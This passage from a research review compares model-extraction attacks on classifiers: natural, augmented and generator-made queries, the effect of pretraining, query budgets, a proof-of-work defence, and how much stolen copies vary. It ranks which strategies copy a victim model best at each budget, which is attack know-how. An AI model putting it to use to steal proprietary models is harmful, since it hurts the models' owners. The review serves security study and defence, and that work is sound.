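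This reply works only if the attacker can get the scans. Researchers disagree about how easily attackers can find suitable data in general. Nguyen and colleagues say that attackers can rarely get a dataset similar to the victim's from the internet, so they give their attacker no realistic data. They also accept that an attack with too many queries becomes unprofitable, so they try to keep the query budget low. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) similarly states that training data are often confidential for commercially critical models, which are the models attackers are most likely to want.

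Oliynyk and colleagues think an attacker with related images is the most threatening kind, because image data are now easy to find. Yet only 18% of the 44 papers they list tested such an attacker.

Both sides can be right about different victims. Film reviews, news articles and pictures of birds are easy to collect. Retinal scans are harder, and a bank's loan records are harder still. An attacker's chance of success therefore depends not only on the model but also on whether its owner holds data that nobody else has.

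### The data inside a pretrained surrogate

Attackers with no examples of their own can also benefit from other people's data by using a pretrained network, which contains information learned from that data. Atli and colleagues list a public pretrained network among the Knockoff Nets attacker's starting resources.

Pretraining on data the attacker already has can account for most of a surrogate's accuracy. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* extends the Knockoff Nets experiments on the classifier of 256 kinds of object. The attacker sent the victim 10,000 images from the victim's own dataset. A surrogate pretrained on ImageNet reached 78.1% accuracy, almost the same as the victim's 78.4%. Without pretraining, the same architecture reached 20.1%.

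The queries were in-distribution both times, so in-distribution data alone weren't enough. With 256 classes, 10,000 images come to about 39 per class, which is very few for training a network from scratch. Pretraining on ImageNet added over a million labelled photographs that aren't included in the query count, and some of them showed the same kinds of object.

Another comparison in the same paper used surrogates without pretraining against a slightly more accurate victim. The surrogate trained on 100,000 ImageNet photographs reached 29.7% accuracy, while the one trained on 10,000 images from the victim's dataset reached 22.4%. The larger set of unrelated images worked better than the smaller in-distribution set, although both surrogates were inaccurate.

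These results qualify Shafran and colleagues' conclusion. In-distribution data may matter more than how the attacker chooses queries, but pretraining can matter more than either when the query budget is small. Oliynyk and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. Across their three victims, a pretrained ResNet-18 had test agreement 31 to 35 points higher than a smaller network trained from scratch when both used 1,000 images, but only 1 to 5 points higher with 45,000. The two surrogates had different architectures, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

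The attack's success also depends on whether the victim was pretrained. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey, summarises Atli and colleagues' work as showing that Knockoff Nets works well even when the surrogate and victim have different architectures, if both are pretrained. Developers now often build classifiers by fine-tuning large public networks, called foundation models, and *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) studies attacks on image classifiers made this way. If an attacker downloads the same foundation model, the surrogate starts with the same features as the victim did.

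Few papers give enough detail for a reader to account for this. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) examines 47 papers on copying image classifiers and finds that 29 don't report whether the surrogate was pretrained. Of the other 18, nine trained it from scratch, seven used pretrained weights and two tried both. Only seven of the 47 papers report how the victim model was initialized.

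The labels that papers give to their data can also understate how much useful data the attacker started with. If the victim trains on one half of a dataset and the attacker uses the other half, Oliynyk and colleagues count the attacker's images as original data, but note that others could call them only related. Some datasets described as unrelated share classes or even images with the victim's training set. Oliynyk and colleagues also classify an attack as data-free even if its generator learned from real photographs, as long as the surrogate never trains on a real image.

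## Which strategy wins at which budget?

When researchers run several strategies against the same image classifier, unaltered real images usually produce the most accurate surrogates at budgets of up to about 50,000 queries. Trained generators can match that accuracy, but they need millions of queries. The ranking changes if the attacker wants adversarial examples or exact weights instead of an accurate copy.

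Rankings are only reliable within a single study, because scores from different studies are hard to compare even when the attacks look identical. Kariyappa and colleagues sent 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs to a house-number classifier that returned soft labels, and their surrogate was 92.8% accurate. Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, but their surrogate was 69.1% accurate. The two groups used different surrogate architectures and learning rates, and either could explain the gap.

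### Augmented and natural queries at 50,000

*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) gave every attack the same budget of 50,000 queries. The victims were two classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100. The attacker knew each victim's architecture and training settings and used them for the surrogate.

The augmented queries came from Papernot and colleagues' method or from Juuti and colleagues' version with random target classes. The natural queries came from the CIFAR collection that the victim hadn't trained on, or from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The table gives the surrogates' accuracy.

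| Victim (accuracy) | Output | Augmented, basic | Augmented, random targets | Other CIFAR collection | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (94.4%) | Soft labels | 41.0% | 43.3% | 79.9% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hard labels | 34.6% | 34.4% | 66.9% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (76.4%) | Soft labels | 16.4% | 18.8% | 51.1% | 60.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Hard labels | 8.6% | 8.1% | 23.2% | 32.9% |

Natural queries won every comparison, by 15 to 44 points. Test agreement gave exactly the same order.

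Hard labels changed which pool was better for copying the CIFAR-10 classifier. CIFAR-100 photographs were one point ahead of Tiny ImageNet with soft labels but more than four points behind with hard labels. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the comparison was between Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which contains only ten kinds of object. Tiny ImageNet led by nine or ten points with either output, although hard labels cut accuracy roughly in half.

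### Fifty thousand photographs or 30 million generated images

Kariyappa and colleagues compared all three kinds of query against four victims that returned soft labels. Their generator attack, MAZE, sent 30 million queries. Knockoff Nets sent every training image from one public collection, or 50,000 to 60,000 queries. Augmentation started with 100 images from the victim's training data and doubled the set six times, to 6,400. The researchers also tried random noise.

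| Victim (accuracy) | Natural pool | MAZE | Natural | Augmented | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (91.0%) | Handwritten digits | 82.9% | 47.3% | 62.7% | 37.6% |
| House numbers (95.3%) | CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 92.8% | 17.2% | 77.7% |
| Traffic signs (97.4%) | CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 89.9% | 12.8% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (92.3%) | CIFAR-100 | 89.9% | 82.6% | 25.1% | 10.0% |

MAZE beat natural queries on three of the four victims, but one of those three was a clothing classifier, and the natural queries used to copy it were handwritten digits, which suited the task poorly. On the other three victims, attacks using natural photographs did between 7.3 points worse and 1.6 points better than MAZE, with one six-hundredth as many queries.

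Augmentation did worse than noise on house numbers and traffic signs. Kariyappa and colleagues think this is partly because the altered images stay too similar to the seeds. Training settings may also have contributed, since poor ones had made augmentation look much worse in Juuti and colleagues' experiments.

Khaled and colleagues got the opposite result for generator-based attacks. They gave Knockoff Nets 50,000 queries and MAZE and DFME 20 million each, again with soft labels, and Knockoff Nets produced the most accurate surrogate for most of their datasets. Truong and colleagues had also failed to reproduce MAZE's accuracy on CIFAR-10, so MAZE's lead in the table is doubtful. With soft labels, 50,000 photographs from a suitable pool seem to work about as well as tens of millions of generated images.

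### Pools that overlap with the victim's data

Natural queries have an unfair advantage if the pool contains images from the victim's own dataset. This probably happened in the comparison in *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023). *FDINET* reports top-3 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the surrogate's three highest-ranked classes. ActiveThief, by Pal and colleagues, selects natural images by active learning, and DaST is another attack that trains a generator.

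| Victim | Augmented, basic | Augmented, random targets | Knockoff Nets | ActiveThief | DFME | DaST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.9% | 62.6% | 97.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 35.2% |
| Traffic signs | 26.8% | 21.7% | 34.3% | 34.0% | 92.7% | 40.1% |
| Skin lesions | 74.4% | 69.5% | 94.9% | 99.5% | 82.6% | 61.4% |

On CIFAR-10, Knockoff Nets and DFME were almost level and far ahead of augmentation. But the natural images came from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 and some of the same images. Yao and colleagues mention this overlap to explain why their detector missed more of these queries. DaST's surrogate had learned very little, given that guessing among ten classes would score 10%.

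The natural queries against CIFAR-10 were therefore partly in-distribution. If the shared images include any from the test set, the surrogate was trained on the victim's outputs for some of the images used to test it. The accuracy table lists no query budgets, so it can't show which attack was more efficient.

CIFAR-100 is a milder case. It comes from the same larger collection of photographs as CIFAR-10, and Khaled and colleagues say that an attacker who uses images from one dataset to query a model trained on the other knows the victim's data distribution. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues treat the two datasets as only similar. However, in their experiments, Tiny ImageNet photographs worked about as well as CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 models, so shared origins probably don't explain why natural queries beat augmented ones.

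The order was very different on traffic signs, where DFME reached 92.7% and Knockoff Nets 34.3%. The natural pool was a set of Chinese traffic signs, which may have been too small or too uniform. Kariyappa and colleagues and Khaled and colleagues used CIFAR-10 photographs to copy traffic-sign classifiers, and their copies reached ordinary accuracies of 89.9% and 92.8%. Apparently, a varied pool of unrelated images can work much better than a narrow pool of relevant ones.

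Yao and colleagues' figures need some caution in general. For their attack on a gender classifier, they report top-3 accuracies from 42.8% to 99.9%, but with only two classes, every top-3 accuracy should be 100%.

### From 100 queries to 20 million

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) covered the widest range of budgets. All its surrogates started from random weights, so pretraining doesn't affect the comparison. The victims were 99.4% accurate on handwritten digits, 96.2% on house numbers and 95.6% on CIFAR-10. The table gives each surrogate's accuracy, with the number of queries in brackets.

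| Queries | Output | Digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, semi-supervised training | Hard labels | 99.5% (8,000) | 97.2% (8,000) | 91.7% (8,000) |
| In-distribution, ordinary training | Hard labels | 98.4% (10,000) | 95.6% (24,000) | 65.7% (9,000) |
| Other photographs | Soft labels | 98.7% (10,000) | 92.5% (24,000) | 64.0% (9,000) |
| Other photographs | Hard labels | 92.7% (10,000) | 87.6% (24,000) | 54.2% (9,000) |
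| Augmented from 150 seeds | Hard labels | 81.4% (10,000) | 26.0% (24,000) | 30.5% (9,000) |
| Generator (DFME) | Soft labels | 95.2% (2 million) | 95.3% (2 million) | 87.2% (20 million) |

The other photographs came from ImageNet for digits and house numbers, and from CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10.

For the attacker with in-distribution images, semi-supervised training with MixMatch raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 26 points with slightly fewer queries. This attacker also had one unlabelled image for every image they sent. With 8,000 queries, the MixMatch attack beat the generator attack on all three victims, although the generator attack used at least 250 times as many queries.

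Soft labels nearly made up for the lack of in-distribution images. When the victim returned only hard labels, in-distribution images beat other photographs by 5.7 to 11.5 points with ordinary training. With soft labels, the other photographs came within about 3 points of in-distribution images with hard labels on house numbers and CIFAR-10, and did slightly better on digits. CIFAR-100 photographs with soft labels reached 87.8% on CIFAR-10 with 30,000 queries, about the same as the generator with 20 million.

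In these tests, Orekondy and colleagues' adaptive policy for choosing photographs reached about half the accuracy of random selection, with 32.0% on CIFAR-10 and 43.9% on house numbers. In their own experiments, the policy had usually helped a little.

The smallest budgets give a surprising result for attackers with only a few real images:

- On digits, 100 queries and another 100 unlabelled images gave 98.0% accuracy with semi-supervised training. Augmenting 150 seeds to 10,000 queries gave 81.4%.
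- On CIFAR-10, 250 queries and another 250 unlabelled images gave 70.4%. Augmenting 150 seeds to 9,000 queries gave 30.5%.

MixMatch also alters images, but only during training, so the alterations use no queries. An attacker with a few hundred real images may therefore do better to send them unaltered and alter them afterwards. The comparison isn't entirely fair to augmentation, because the MixMatch surrogates used a different architecture and trained for longer.

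The augmented surrogates' accuracy rose quickly at first, then levelled off as the attacker sent more queries. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest that the later images contain too little new information. Their exact figures for augmentation are uncertain because one table gives 26.0% for house numbers and another gives 44.6% for almost the same number of queries.

More unlabelled images would help the semi-supervised attacker further, as they did in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments.

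### The best-supported strategy at each budget

The next table covers attackers who want their copy of an image classifier to have high accuracy or test agreement. "Same" means the entry to its left still has the best support, since an attacker doesn't have to use the whole budget. Blank cells are combinations these studies didn't test.

| What the attacker has | Hundreds of queries | Thousands | Tens of thousands | Millions |
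|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many in-distribution images | Unaltered images, semi-supervised training | Same | Same | Same |
| Related public images | | Unaltered images | Same | Generator pretrained on the images |
| A few hundred real images or fewer | Unaltered images, semi-supervised training | Same | Same | Generator guided by the images |
| No real images | | Images from a public diffusion model | Same | Generator trained with two surrogates |

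The evidence is strongest for in-distribution images and for tens of thousands of related photographs, where several studies agree. The entries for attackers with a few real images and fewer than a million queries rest mainly on tests by Dziedzic and colleagues, who didn't try combining semi-supervised training with altered queries. The combination might work better than either method alone.

With millions of queries, an attacker can use a few real images to guide a generator. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave MAZE 100 training images, its surrogates reached 97% to 100% of the victims' accuracy. Surrogates trained by augmenting 100 images reached less than 30% on three of the four victims.

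The other large-budget entries come from attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers and similar victims. Sanyal and colleagues' generator did better after pretraining on varied photographs than after pretraining on drawn shapes. Beetham and colleagues' two surrogates did at least as well as DFME on every victim.

The diffusion-model entries are based on Oliynyk and colleagues' 2025 experiments with hard labels. They didn't compare diffusion-generated images with images from another source for an attacker who has no photographs.

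### When the goal changes

Accuracy and test agreement usually rank the strategies alike because they can differ only on inputs that the victim gets wrong. If the victim is 96% accurate, the two scores can't be more than 4 points apart. In Dziedzic and colleagues' tests, the gap between the scores was less than 2 points, but it changed one ranking. On house numbers, the generator had slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training on in-distribution images (95.3% against 95.6%) but higher agreement (97.2% against 95.3%).

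The choice of measure could matter more when the victim is less accurate. For a CIFAR-100 classifier that is 76% accurate, the gap between measures could reach 24 points, although the largest gap in Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' tests was under 5.

The evidence for augmentation is much stronger when the attacker wants adversarial examples that transfer. In Juuti and colleagues' experiments on traffic signs, the best version of augmentation gave more than twice the targeted transfer rate of 50 real images per class. Papernot and colleagues designed augmentation for this purpose, so its low accuracy in the comparisons above is a poor measure of how well it achieves it.

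There is no equally direct evidence on whether altered images or a trained generator would give better transfer. The comparisons above between generators, natural queries and augmentation measured only accuracy or agreement.

An attacker who wants a network's exact weights needs inputs synthesized for that purpose, like those in the direct-recovery attacks. Sending more photographs would help a surrogate imitate the network but wouldn't necessarily reveal its weights.

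### When the output or the type of data changes

Hard labels are a particular problem for generators that rely on small changes in the victim's probabilities. They lowered DFME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 20 points in Beetham and colleagues' tests. In Dziedzic and colleagues' tests with 30,000 CIFAR-100 photographs, accuracy fell by about 10 points, from 87.8% to 78.1%. Newer generator attacks work better with hard labels, so these results don't show that photographs always have the advantage.

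The operator can also change how much computation a customer must do for each kind of query. Dziedzic and colleagues tested a defence that makes customers solve a computational puzzle before they see an answer. The defence estimates how much a query reveals by training many models on separate parts of the training data and measuring how much they disagree about the query. Customers whose queries seem to reveal an unusually large amount get harder puzzles.

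On CIFAR-10, the defence raised the time for 8,000 in-distribution queries from 132 to 163 seconds. The time for 30,000 CIFAR-100 photographs rose from about 8 minutes to 24 hours, and the time for DFME rose from under 4 days to 34 days. Augmented images were hardly affected, taking 200 seconds for 9,000 queries, but they produced a poor surrogate. An attacker limited by computing time therefore has even more reason to use in-distribution images against this defence.

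For tabular data, invented inputs can be the best choice from the start. Tramèr and colleagues used them to copy two-class logistic regression models perfectly, so real records could hardly have improved the result. Their first copy of a spam filter was an exception, because it did much worse on real e-mails than on random inputs.

Results for text classifiers are closer to the usual ranking for images, since Wikipedia text beat random words in all of Krishna and colleagues' main tests. None of the strategy comparisons above used graph data, such as a network of linked customers or web pages, so their rankings may not apply to classifiers that do.

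### What agreement with one victim proves

Two surrogates can both have high test agreement with a victim and still differ from each other. If each agrees with the same two-class victim on 95% of inputs, and there is no overlap between the inputs they get wrong, they disagree with each other on 10%.

In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) studied this problem using Rashomon sets, groups of models that perform about equally well on the same data. They ran two extraction attacks on classifiers of census records, medical images and financial text. They made hundreds or thousands of variants of each surrogate using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, at rates from 1% to 10%.

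They used two measures of how often the variants' answers differed from a reference model's. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one variant disagrees with the reference model. Discrepancy is the largest share on which any single variant disagrees with it.

For a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, the variants agreed with the victim about 96% of the time. But ambiguity rose from about 30% to over 70% as the dropout rate increased, while discrepancy stayed below 4.4%.

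Ambiguity can be high even when every variant is a close copy, because it grows with the number of variants. If each of 5,000 variants gives a different answer for a random 0.1% of patients, over 99% of patients will get a different answer from at least one variant. Something similar seems to have happened with a classifier that predicted whether people had moved house. Ambiguity reached 100% at low dropout rates, although discrepancy was close to zero.

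Discrepancy is more useful for judging one stolen model. For a classifier that predicted income, discrepancy was 8% to 10% at low dropout rates, so a variant with similar overall agreement could give a different answer for up to one person in ten. The variants also differed in how evenly they treated Black and white people. An attacker who stole this model to predict the victim's decisions about particular people could be wrong about many of them despite a good average score.

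Dropout only produces variants close to one surrogate, so other attackers wouldn't necessarily get the same models. Jagielski and colleagues' experiment on clothing pictures gives more direct evidence of what other attackers would get, because they trained their surrogates separately and those surrogates also disagreed on some test images.

Baltz and colleagues drew all their queries from held-out parts of the victims' own datasets, so they didn't test which of natural, augmented or synthesized queries best narrow down the possible copies. But the choice of attack affected the result. On financial text, the surrogates from the two attacks agreed with the victim 93.1% and 94.5% of the time at the lowest dropout rate. At higher dropout rates, ambiguity reached 86.8% for the first attack and 77.2% for the second.
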